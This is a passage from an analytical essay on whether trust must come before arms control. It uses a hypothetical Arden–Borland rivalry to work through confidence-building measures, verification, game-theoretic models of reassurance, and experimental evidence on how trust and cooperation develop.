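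Advance notice of exercises is the standard example. Suppose Borland's analysts see a 1 per cent chance that any large movement of Arden's troops is the start of an attack. Arden then promises to announce its exercises, and does so 96 per cent of the time. The analysts think that if Arden were really attacking, there would be a 50 per cent chance that it would announce a fake exercise as cover. The chance that a movement is an attack then falls to about 0.5 per cent if Arden announces it and rises to about 11 per cent if it doesn't. Borland can relax during most exercises and focus on unannounced movements. Observers would help further, because a fake exercise is harder to stage in front of foreign officers.

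This benefit does not depend on goodwill. Borland's analysts can keep thinking the worst of Arden's government and still avoid a panic over a routine exercise.

Supporters also expect the measures to change the people who carry them out. Officers who exchange notices every month know whom to call when something goes wrong, and they keep a small promise each time they send an accurate notice. Fisher writes that the European measures were supposed to turn certainty about military plans into mutual trust over time.

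The evidence for this larger effect is weak. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) found little indication that the Cold War measures made participants confident of each other's benign intent, and exercises remained a source of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, credits the measures with an essential role in improving East–West relations, though he grants they were secondary to formal arms control. Both could be partly right, since a hotline may improve relations by preventing a dangerous mistake without persuading either side that the other means well.

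In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argues that enthusiasts have oversold these measures. She says they take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states, can fail just as easily, and achieve less. That challenges the main practical argument for starting with small steps, that they are easier. If two years of talks would produce either a hotline or a cap on missiles, diplomats should probably spend them on the cap. Supporters of small steps can answer that the cap may be unattainable, but they then have to show that the hotline is attainable.

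She also objects to how loosely people use the term. Fisher reports that Desjardins found specialists relabelling many kinds of ordinary contact between states as confidence-building, while the aim shifted from military security to general cooperation. Governments might then keep the process going even if it made them less secure.

Small measures meant to lead to arms limits can also become a substitute for them if one side makes the measures another precondition. Arden, for example, might refuse to discuss missile numbers until the hotline has worked well for five years. Such measures also mostly make the existing situation safer, which suits Arden if it already controls the strait. Borland, which wants the strait, may see them as a polite request to accept its loss.

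### Whether political change has to come first

The Canadian researcher James Macintosh accepted that confidence-building could help transform a hostile relationship, but only when conditions supported it. In *Confidence building in the arms control process* (1996), he calls this a "transformation view" and argues that the process can focus and amplify a political change that is already possible, but cannot create one. If he is right, Arden and Borland should not expect a hotline to end their rivalry while both governments are content to continue it.

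Fisher, drawing on an earlier sceptical paper by Macintosh, separates three possibilities for Europe: the measures changed how the two sides saw each other, they helped along a change that had already begun, or they made no difference. She concludes that nobody has established a causal link. European states had also largely accepted the postwar borders before they agreed on the Helsinki measures of 1975, which favours the agreement-first view.

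Other regions fit that view less well. Fisher points out that India and Pakistan, and states in the Middle East, adopted modest measures without recognising each other's territorial claims. The order of the measures also varied, with aerial inspections among the first in the Middle East but introduced in Europe only with the Stockholm agreement of 1986. Some conditions seem necessary. In a study of the Middle East that Fisher cites, Ariel Levite and Emily Landau list shared discomfort with the status quo, recognition that suspicion is part of the problem, some direct contact, and leaders strong enough to win support at home. None of these requires the two sides to trust each other or to have settled their dispute.

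India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after Fisher's essay appeared, so their measures had not transformed the relationship. Macintosh would have predicted this, but their case still counts against the claim that a settlement must come before any concrete step. A government that favors taking steps first can accept Macintosh's point if it wants the steps mainly to prevent accidents, but less easily if it has promised its public that they will lead to peace.

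### Unilateral restraint towards China

Several writers have applied these ideas to China. Ashford (2021), in *Reality Check #1*, argued that Washington had focused too much on building up its forces and urged new confidence-building measures with both China and Russia. Lubianetsky (2024), then an undergraduate, went further in *New Nuclear Age, New Nuclear Problems* and proposed that the United States restrain itself first and invite China to respond. The paper builds on what the arms-control scholars Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams call behavioural arms control. Kühn and Williams want states to make informal commitments about military conduct, in nuclear and other fields, that constrain them in practice.

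The model is President George H. W. Bush's nuclear initiatives of the early 1990s. A handful of officials drafted them within three weeks, and Moscow responded with its own cuts. Lubianetsky does not expect China to match a cut in warheads, because China's arsenal is much smaller. The proposed steps therefore address things that make China want more weapons or could cause a crisis to escalate. They include pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions that involve AI, stop testing anti-satellite weapons, and refrain from cyberattacks on early-warning satellites. Washington could also limit its missile defences in East Asia, which Chinese officials fear could weaken China's ability to retaliate.

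Some of these steps would be more convincing than others. China could observe an anti-satellite test or a missile-defence battery, but it would have great difficulty checking a promise about cyber targets. Osgood wanted the early steps to be as easy to verify as possible. Washington would also give up more by limiting missile defences than by making a pledge about AI, so Beijing could infer more about American intentions from the limit.

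Lubianetsky counts it as an advantage that Washington could reverse any step with little loss if China did not respond. That makes it easier to win domestic support for the proposal, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to discount it, since a government with hostile aims could make the same offer at little risk. The proposal also departs from GRIT, because Osgood would have kept taking steps through a long silence. If Washington held back missile defences for two years without a reply, Beijing would have better evidence of American intentions, but the administration would struggle to defend the policy to Congress.

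## The case that verification can stand in for trust

Under Osgood's plan, Arden would keep taking steps without knowing what Borland will do. A more cautious government would want a treaty it could sign without believing anything the other side says. To sign one, Arden needs a good chance of catching Borland if it cheats, and a response that would hurt Borland more than cheating would help it. If Borland has the same protection against Arden, both can comply out of self-interest. They don't have to settle their quarrel over the strait, and neither has to make a concession first.

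### How much the future has to count

The best-known argument for this view began with a computer tournament. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes inviting experts to submit programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won both the first round and a second round with 62 entries. Axelrod concluded that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". His main historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where enemy soldiers often avoided harming each other between battles. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could punish the other for breaking the arrangement.

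In his version of the game, each player earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who exploits the other's cooperation earns 5, and the victim earns nothing. A point in the next round is worth only *w* times a point now, because players are impatient and the relationship may end. Suppose Arden plays tit-for-tat. If Borland always cooperates, it earns

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

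If Borland always defects, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

When *w* is 0.9, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. When *w* is 0.3, cooperation earns about 4.3 and defection about 5.4. With these payoffs, cooperating beats constant defection whenever *w* is above one half. But Borland could also cheat every other round, and cooperation is at least as good as that only if *w* is two-thirds or more, meaning that the next round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the present one. Borland then cooperates even though it has the preferences of a greedy state.

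The sums are based on Arden noticing cheating at once. Now let *w* be 0.9, and let Arden stop cooperating for good only once it discovers the cheating. If discovery takes six rounds, Borland earns about 28.7 points by cheating, less than the 30 it would earn honestly. If it takes seven, cheating earns about 30.9. This is why Axelrod thinks arms agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations soon enough.

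But durability alone does not get cooperation started. Axelrod also proves that constant defection is stable, since a player who expects the other to defect gains nothing by cooperating. Arden therefore needs some reason to think Borland will reciprocate. Let *p* be the probability that Borland plays tit-for-tat rather than always defecting. When *w* is 0.9, Arden's expected score is 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) if it plays tit-for-tat and 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) if it always defects. Tit-for-tat is better if *p* is above about 6 per cent.

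That is very little trust, but the figure depends on how much Arden would lose from one betrayal. If the loss were 50 points, *p* would have to be above about 76 per cent. The gains from long-term cooperation cannot make up for a first step that might be fatal, so the steps have to be small or verification very fast.

### Holding out for a better treaty

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to choose a treaty before they can enforce it. In his model, two states can sign either of two treaties. Both would rather have either treaty than none, but each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and the delay hurts both. Once one concedes, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the treaty they chose.

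A long future makes that treaty easier to enforce, as in Axelrod's account. It also makes each side more stubborn in bargaining, because the winner will enjoy the better terms for longer and a month's delay matters less by comparison. In one of Fearon's examples, the better treaty is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the two sides agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If leaders discounted the future by 5 per cent a year instead, the average wait would be two years by his formula.

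The model allows only two treaties, and Fearon grants that the result may not hold if states can make compromise offers. But disputes over order may fit the model fairly well, because only one side can go first. Arden wants a treaty that opens with disclosure, and Borland wants one that opens with a declaration of partnership. Each may prefer the other's version to no treaty at all and still refuse it for years, hoping the other will give in. In that case they are bargaining over terms when they argue about order, and more trust would not necessarily end the dispute.

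Fearon finds this reasoning in a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave Washington bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine. Fearon thinks Eisenhower and Dulles saw the race as costly but expected better terms if they waited. An outside observer would find it hard to tell which view is right, because Washington would refuse an agreement in either case.

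According to Perry World House, a Russian official who wanted to revive nuclear arms control today would have to overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine.

Arden could vary its offers to try to find out whether Borland is bargaining or afraid. If Borland fears an attack, a measure that protects its missiles should change its answer, while a trade concession should not. If Borland is holding out for better terms, the trade concession might work just as well.

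In Fearon's model, governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a treaty they don't expect to be able to enforce. The serious negotiations that historians study are therefore mostly ones in which verification already looked possible, which makes it seem less of an obstacle than it is.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states don't simply check more, even if checking can replace trust. They argue that inspection must reveal enough that cheating would probably fail, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned. When the least inspection that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely accept, no treaty is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

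They find, surprisingly, that if inspectors learn only whether the other side is complying, a treaty is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Arden would discover any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. In their account, a treaty becomes hard to reach because inspectors could also learn other secrets near the weapons.

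Suppose, for example, that Borland has a small arsenal that depends on secrecy, with one missile at each of 100 hidden sites, and Arden has found 40 of the sites. In a surprise attack, Arden would destroy nine out of ten missiles at the sites it knows, so 64 would survive. Arden's defences would stop four out of five of those, so about 13 would get through. Borland's generals think they need at least 10 to get through to deter an attack.

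Arden now asks to inspect 70 sites, the fewest that would convince it that Borland is not hiding extra missiles. Borland asks Arden to limit its defences so that they stop only three in five missiles.

| What the two sides do | Sites Arden knows | Missiles that survive an attack | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 40 | 64 | 13 |
| Only Borland acts, by admitting inspectors | 70 | 37 | 7 |
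| Only Arden acts, by limiting its defences | 40 | 64 | 26 |
| Both act | 70 | 37 | 15 |

"Transparency first" would leave Borland unable to deter an attack until Arden did its part. Arden could offer to open all its own sites in exchange, but with 2,000 missiles it would risk very little. Scrapping half of Arden's arsenal would not help Borland much either, because 1,000 missiles are still more than enough to attack 70 sites. China, which also has the smaller arsenal, objects to transparency on similar grounds.

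Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not check the office or the palaces without learning how to reach him, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

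Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. This is probably too strong. By their own account, Washington was trying to remove Saddam throughout the period, so even perfect inspections might not have satisfied it. The case does show that a government can refuse inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

Inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted it partly because inspectors would have seen how far its military stocks had run down. British officials worried that France would then doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany.

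### Whether accepting inspectors takes trust

One objection is that Borland must already trust Arden quite a lot to let its inspectors in. Fearon recounts that when the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use inspections for spying, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared the inspector to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Earlier American proposals such as the Baruch Plan and Open Skies raised the same suspicion. Neutral inspectors only partly solve the problem, because both sides must trust them too. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

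In their model, Borland does not need to trust Arden, because it accepts only inspections that Arden would gain nothing by exploiting. But the model assumes that each government knows what the other would gain or lose from a war, whereas real governments have to guess. With verification, Arden does not have to take Borland's declarations on trust, but Borland still has to judge what Arden would do with a list of missile sites, and that judgement is very close to trust.

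Defenders of verification can reply that access can grow in stages, the remedy Jervis took from Schelling. Axelrod gives the example of Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war, which Henry Kissinger arranged in steps that matched Egyptian moves towards normal relations.

Borland could do the same by showing Arden ten more sites at a time. After each group, Arden would limit its defences further, so that the share of missiles getting past them rose from 20 per cent to 27, then 33, then 40. Even if Borland went first at every stage, at least 11 of its missiles would always get through, so it could begin without relying on Arden's good faith for its survival.

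Stages do not remove the danger entirely. Once Arden knows 70 sites, it could restore its defences, and only about seven missiles would get through. Borland would have to move its missiles before Arden finished rebuilding, so it should ask Arden to dismantle interceptors, which take time to replace, rather than just switch them off.

Negotiators can also narrow what inspectors see. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about American technology. In the second round they proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also dropped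 their opposition, having concluded that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than military strength.

The resulting inspections could miss some violations, but both governments thought they would catch enough. Coe and Vaynman explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in a similar way. Inspectors could monitor reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but the deal did not provide for monitoring military bases, where inspections might have revealed targets to bomb.

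### "Trust, but verify"

The treaty that came out of those missile talks made the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" famous. Reagan (1987) quoted it in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told him, "You repeat that at every meeting." The treaty let each side's inspectors live on the other's territory, and Reagan called its verification rules the strictest in history, so checking was more than the precaution the proverb suggests. He hoped the treaty would start a working relationship, so he was not treating that relationship as a precondition.

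In his farewell address, Reagan (1989) paired "trust but verify" with "play, but cut the cards". A player who cuts the deck does not rely on the dealer's honesty. On this reading, "trust" means little more than being willing to negotiate.

The proverb does not settle how much each side must see, whether the side with more to lose should have to open up first, or how to respond to a violation. Reagan's advice was to "pull your punches" at first and "pull the plug" if the other side persisted. Axelrod also favours a moderate response but wants it early, because small violations that go unanswered encourage larger ones.

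Critics doubt that governments will respond to violations at all. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) includes the complaint that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the arms-control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, better inspection will do only limited good. Suppose Borland would gain 20 points by cheating and lose 50 if Arden retaliated. Inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations, but Arden acts on only half of those. Borland's expected loss from cheating is then 20 points, equal to its gain. Catching every violation would raise that loss to 25, while acting on every violation the inspectors already catch would raise it to 40.

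### Limits and inspection together

If verification can stand in for trust, limits and inspection should take effect together, and each side should take on about the same risk. In the table, inspection without a limit leaves Borland unable to deter an attack, and a limit without inspection doubles the number of missiles that could reach Arden. When both take effect together, that number changes little.

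Two sides can take equal risks without giving up equal numbers of weapons. By Reagan's count, the 1987 treaty removed more than 1,500 deployed Soviet warheads and about 400 American ones. The two sides also don't have to negotiate every part of an agreement at the same time. The American and Soviet delegations were still arguing about inspection after they had settled the limits.

States can agree to limits without inspectors if each side can watch the other from outside. Coe and Vaynman note that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Checking is harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses, and military AI is a current example. Vaynman and Volpe examine the dual-use problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

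On this view, the declaration of partnership that Borland wants matters little, since no inspector can check it. Arden might still agree to it as part of a deal, as Fearon's model allows. The view would be hard to defend if rivals often accepted deep cuts they could not check, or if weaker states often opened their secret sites long before they received anything in return.

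## Can a first step prove good intentions when trust is low?

The steps-first view depends on there being a first step that a well-meaning government would risk but a hostile one would lose too much by imitating. A hotline is too small a step, because a hostile government would install one too, and a deep cut in missiles is too large, because a frightened government would not make it first. Political scientists call a step that meets both conditions a costly signal. Reassurance is their term for the effort to convince a rival that one will not exploit it.

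Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a formal model to work out when a first step can prove good intentions. His central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In a 2005 book he went further and concluded that states which only want security can always find a suitable signal, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this conclusion on students who played Kydd's game for money.

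### Two rounds with an unknown partner

Each of the two players is either benign, with the Stag Hunt preferences described earlier, or hostile, with the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other player is benign, written here as *t*.

They play two rounds, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. After the first round, each sees what the other did. Yoder and Haynes used these payoffs for the second round:

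| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 2/3 | 1 |
| Neither cooperates | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | 0 | 0 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *a*, so *a* is the size of the first step relative to the second. If *a* is 0.2, a benign player earns 0.2 in the first round when both cooperate.

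If there were only one round, a benign player would cooperate only when *t* was at least one half. Cooperating instead of defecting gains it a third of a point if the other player is benign and also cooperates, and loses it a third of a point if the other is hostile. With *t* below one half, two benign players would both defect and earn a third of a point each, although they would have earned one point each by cooperating. The first round is meant to raise their trust enough to avoid this.

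### The window for an honest signal

Suppose both players expect a benign player to cooperate in the first round and a hostile one to defect. The first move then reveals each player's type, and two benign players go on to cooperate when more is at stake. This works only if neither type would do better by behaving like the other.

A hostile player that copies a benign one gives up a third of the first round's stakes, whatever its partner does. It earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1 from a partner who cooperates, and nothing when it could have earned 1/3 from a partner who defects. In return, it has a chance *t* of having fooled a benign partner, whom it can exploit in the second round for 1 point when it would otherwise have earned 1/3. Copying therefore does not pay if

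*a*/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, or *a* ≥ 2*t*.

If the first step is smaller than this, a hostile player will be tempted to take it and wait until the second round to betray the other side.

A benign player can win the same prize, since it has a chance *t* of earning 1 in the second round and not 1/3. But it pays less for the chance. It loses a third of the first round's stakes if its partner is hostile, and gains a third if its partner is benign, so its average cost is (1 − *t*)*a*/3 − *ta*/3, or (1 − 2*t*)*a*/3. Cooperating first is worthwhile if

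(1 − 2*t*)*a*/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, or *a* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If the first step is larger than this, even a benign player would rather give up the chance of a partnership than risk so much on a stranger. This upper limit applies only when *t* is below one half. When *t* is higher, a benign player will cooperate first at any stakes.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest step a hostile player will not copy | Largest step a benign player will risk |
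|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

The window exists because only the benign player is glad when both cooperate, while being exploited hurts both types equally. When trust is low, a benign player so rarely meets another that cooperating hurts it almost as much as it hurts a hostile player, and the two limits nearly meet. A small gap remains as long as the benign player's partner might also be benign, because that chance makes cooperating hurt the benign player slightly less.

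Suppose Arden and Borland ultimately want a treaty that would scrap 1,000 missiles on each side, and each government values a step in proportion to the number of missiles it covers. If trust is 10 per cent, the first step has to cover between 200 and 250 missiles. If trust is 1 per cent, a first step covering 20 missiles would work, but 21 would be too many.

So Kydd can be right that a suitable step always exists, even if his critics are right that governments would struggle to find it. Many of these critics are offensive realists, who think states can't learn enough about each other's intentions and must assume the worst. According to Yoder and Haynes, they describe a "Goldilocks problem" in which a cooperative step is nearly always too safe to be convincing or too dangerous to take. The table suggests that this description fits rivals with very little trust, but fits much less well when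 trust is around one third.

The calculation also assumes that each player expects a benign partner to cooperate first. If Arden thinks that even a benign Borland will refuse the first step, Arden gains nothing by taking it, and both can defect in both rounds whatever their types. Kydd sets this outcome aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, who call it unrealistic for players with enough trust in each other. That reason is weakest for bitter rivals, who most need reassurance.

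Verification can widen the window. Suppose inspectors would discover a first-round betrayal quickly enough to halve the victim's loss, so that the victim earns *a*/6 instead of zero. With trust at 10 per cent, the first step could then be between about 0.36 and 0.57, rather than between 0.20 and 0.25. Benign players can accept a larger risk, and a hostile player loses more by copying the larger step. Inspection can therefore support signalling, at least when inspectors can check the first step without learning too much else.

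### What happened when students played it

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at a Purdue University economics laboratory and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the computer randomly paired two players, assigned their types, and told them the probability that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which the best outcome paid a dollar. Between the rounds, each player guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and reported their confidence in the guess.

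Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, reasoning that a theory that failed under these would be unlikely to do well under harder ones. If the students had behaved as the model predicts, benign players would have cooperated first in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and pairs of benign players would always have cooperated in the second round in 14 of them.

The students responded to the stakes as Kydd predicted. As the first round became more valuable, hostile players quickly stopped cooperating in it, while benign players held steady up to a value of 0.6 and then became more cautious. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Players' trust also rose more after a cooperative move at high stakes than after one at low stakes. Benign pairs were most likely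 to end up cooperating when the first round had moderate stakes.

But pairs of benign players failed far more often than the model predicts. Across all three levels of trust, their success rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, when the first round was worth 0.6. When players knew that two partners in three were benign, it peaked at 54 per cent. When only one in three was benign, benign pairs failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Stakes of 0.8 and 1 lie inside the window, where by Kydd's reasoning every benign pair should have succeeded.

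Excessive pessimism seems to explain much of the failure. Yoder and Haynes calculated when a benign player would have done better by cooperating first, given how the other students behaved. In those conditions, benign players still defected 43 per cent of the time. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6, for example, cooperating first earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. The players who defected against their own interest also learned less from their partners. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their estimate that the partner was benign by about 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points for those who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Behaviour barely changed with practice over a session of 24 to 43 games. Yoder and Haynes accept that some of the defectors may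 have disliked risk, but that would not explain why they guessed less accurately.

This is good evidence that a costly step can build trust between strangers who have made no agreement, which supports the steps-first view. But it is also evidence against the strong version of that view, that the right step works however little trust there is at the start. When there was less trust, benign players took the first step less often and fewer pairs succeeded.

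Defenders of the agreement-first view can fairly say that low trust is a real obstacle, but it does not make concrete steps useless. At the lowest level of trust Yoder and Haynes tested, between 20 and 40 per cent of benign pairs still succeeded at middling stakes. That level was not very low, however. They did not test a trust of 10 per cent, at which the window is about a twenty-fifth as wide as it is at one third, and students would presumably have missed the narrower window more often.

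### Cooperating before trusting

In Kydd's game, a frightened player can protect itself only by defecting. Yamagishi and colleagues designed a game that adds another option. Each round, each player receives ten coins and chooses how many to entrust to a partner, who either returns them doubled or keeps them at their original value. A frightened player can entrust a single coin and return every coin it receives, so it cooperates fully while risking little.

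Players changed partners for about the first 24 rounds, then kept one partner for the rest of the session. In a comparison group, a computer decided how many coins each player entrusted, so players could choose only whether to return them. Americans returned the coins 58 per cent of the time in the comparison group and 90 per cent when they could choose how much to entrust. Among Japanese players the rate rose from 66 to 76 per cent, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit depended on keeping the same partner. When players could choose how much to entrust but changed partners every round, Americans cooperated 53 per cent of the time and Japanese 47 per cent.

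An earlier experiment in Japan is less encouraging for hostile states. Weeks beforehand, the researchers asked people whether they thought most others were honest and trustworthy, then paired high trusters together and low trusters together. Some players could raise or lower their exposure by scaling all their payoffs, good and bad, up or down. This option raised cooperation among high trusters from 45 to 82 per cent. Low trusters cooperated 49 per cent of the time with the option and 53 per cent without it. Even in the last eight of the 48 rounds, after ample time to build a relationship, low trusters cooperated 67 per cent of the time with the option and 73 per cent without it. With only 20 people in each group, these small differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the option helped low trusters, who most needed help.

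Yamagishi and colleagues conclude from the whole series that "it is cooperation which leads to trust, not the other way around". Their best evidence is that cooperation rose before trust did. When Japanese players learned that they would keep the same partner, the rate at which they returned coins rose at once to about 80 per cent, but the number they entrusted stayed low at first and caught up only after about six rounds in which partners had proved reliable. The most common type of player always returned coins and limited losses by adjusting how many to entrust. These players also earned the most, about 651 yen on average. Players who followed a version of tit-for-tat, answering a partner's defection by keeping coins as well as entrusting fewer, made 477 yen.

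The causal claim is weaker than the timing suggests. To support it, the researchers sorted players afterwards by whether they had ever kept a partner's coins in their first twelve rounds together. The 45 who never had went from entrusting about five coins to nearly all ten, while the other 53 went from about four to about six. But the groups were not randomly assigned. The players who never kept a partner's coins entrusted more from the beginning, so they may have been more trusting people. The researchers had also matched partners by how much they cooperated in the opening rounds, so cooperative players tended to have cooperative partners and good reason to trust them.

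Even in this game, somebody has to take a small risk before anyone can cooperate, because a player who receives no coins has nothing to return. The claim that cooperation leads to trust is more plausible if it describes a loop, in which taking a small risk allows cooperation and cooperation encourages players to risk more. Low trusters can enter this loop too. In the earlier experiment, they also risked more over time, though the increase was much slower than among high trusters.

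For Arden, the equivalent of returning the coins is a step that helps Borland without making Arden much easier to attack, such as ending bomber flights along Borland's coast. Such steps are worth looking for, and a government can keep taking them while still suspicious. Disclosing missile sites is closer to entrusting coins, and on this evidence it should come later and in small amounts.

Small instalments let suspicious partners trade safely, but they reveal little about how a partner would act if the temptation were large, which is the information Kydd's first step is meant to provide. In another version of the game, players received 30 yen at a time and could entrust it in instalments of 5, waiting for each to come back before sending the next. They entrusted 99 per cent of their money and returned what they received 95 per cent of the time. Yamagishi and colleagues describe this as a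 situation in which people do not need to trust each other, because nobody would ruin a profitable relationship for 5 yen. When they later charged players a fee for each transfer, which made tiny instalments pointless, the share of money returned fell from 93 to 87 per cent.

### Whether a statement has to come first

The players in these games mostly could not talk to each other. Under GRIT, Osgood's plan of announced unilateral steps, a government explains itself before it acts, and psychologists have tested whether this matters. In a 1978 review cited by Yamagishi and colleagues, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold concluded that following Osgood's rules builds trust and cooperation. In experiments published in 1986, Lindskold and colleagues separately tested two kinds of announcement that the rules call for. They found that a general announcement of cooperative intent was necessary and sufficient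 for the plan to work, and that announcing each specific act in advance added nothing.

Kydd's model suggests why an announcement can help even though a hostile player could make the same one just as easily. Arden cannot prove that it is benign with words alone, but it can tell a benign Borland that it thinks cooperation is possible and means its next move as a signal. This would help when two benign players would otherwise both defect because neither expects the other to try cooperating. If so, Yoder and Haynes's results, which come from students who did not communicate, understate what governments could achieve by taking a step and explaining it.

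The 1986 result gives the agreement-first view some support, since a statement of purpose may have to come before the steps. But Arden can make that statement alone, without Borland signing it or the two governments settling what partnership means. Borland's request for a joint declaration goes considerably beyond what the laboratory evidence can justify, although Arden might satisfy part of it with a public statement, without giving up much.

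Governments should not drop specific announcements just because they added nothing in the laboratory. A player in a laboratory sees at once what the other has done, but a general watching missiles move on a satellite image may need to know beforehand that they are being taken away to be scrapped.

### How closely trust and cooperation go together

Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined 212 results from studies conducted between 1960 and 2011. All the studies used games in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Expecting a partner to cooperate had a correlation of 0.58 with cooperating oneself, which is high for psychology, while a general belief that people are trustworthy had a correlation of only 0.26. Arden's expectations of Borland therefore probably matter more than whether Arden's leaders believe people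 are generally trustworthy. This suggests that generalized trust has less influence on a single exchange between two rivals, but it does not refute Rathbun, who thinks such trust matters most for open-ended commitments to many partners.

The relationship also depended on how strongly the players' interests conflicted. Balliet and Van Lange measured this with an index that divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A lower index means a sharper conflict. The hostile player's payoffs in the table above give an index of (2/3 − 1/3)/(1 − 0), or 0.33. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 in studies with an index of 0.33, and 0.45 in studies with an index of 0.50, where there was less to gain from betrayal.

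Advocates of reaching agreement first could use this finding. If trust matters most where betrayal is most tempting, governments can set up a hotline without it but may need it to cut missiles. The finding would also justify starting with steps that offer little temptation to betray, although a hostile state will willingly take those too.

None of these correlations shows whether trust or cooperation comes first. People who have decided to cooperate may assume that others will do the same, or may say so to justify their choice. Researchers asked players about their expectations before the choice in some studies and after it in others, and the correlation was about the same. This result is consistent with trust causing cooperation, but also with players expecting others to behave as they do.

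### Reassurance through decisions at home

If every military step is either too easy to prove good intentions or too dangerous to take, a government could try to reassure its rival with a non-military decision. In a 2026 article, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often better than arms reductions for building trust between rivals. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* explains that these policies can help show a state's intentions abroad without letting an untrustworthy rival exploit that state.

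Suppose Borland's government is considering whether to release its political prisoners. If it wants peace and a freer society, it gains from the release whatever Arden does next. If it wants to seize the strait and keep strict control at home, it loses by releasing them, so it would do so only if fooling Arden were worth the loss. In Kydd's game, fooling Arden is worth 2*t*/3, or less than 0.07 points when trust is 10 per cent. If a hostile government would lose more than this, it would not release the prisoners, so the release would show good intentions. The range of gestures that work was narrow for missiles, but here it has no upper limit, because a benign government wants to make the gesture anyway.

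This example assumes that peaceful governments always want reform at home and aggressive ones never do, but the real connection is looser. Suppose 60 per cent of benign governments and 20 per cent of hostile ones would release the prisoners if they were in Borland's position. If Arden's trust starts at 10 per cent, the release should raise it to 25 per cent. Arden would still think Borland is probably hostile. But if Arden did something comparable and Borland's trust rose by the same amount, the window for a first military step would widen from 0.20–0.25 to 0.5–1, giving the two governments a much better chance of choosing a step of the right size. Domestic decisions may therefore be most useful as preparation for arms control.

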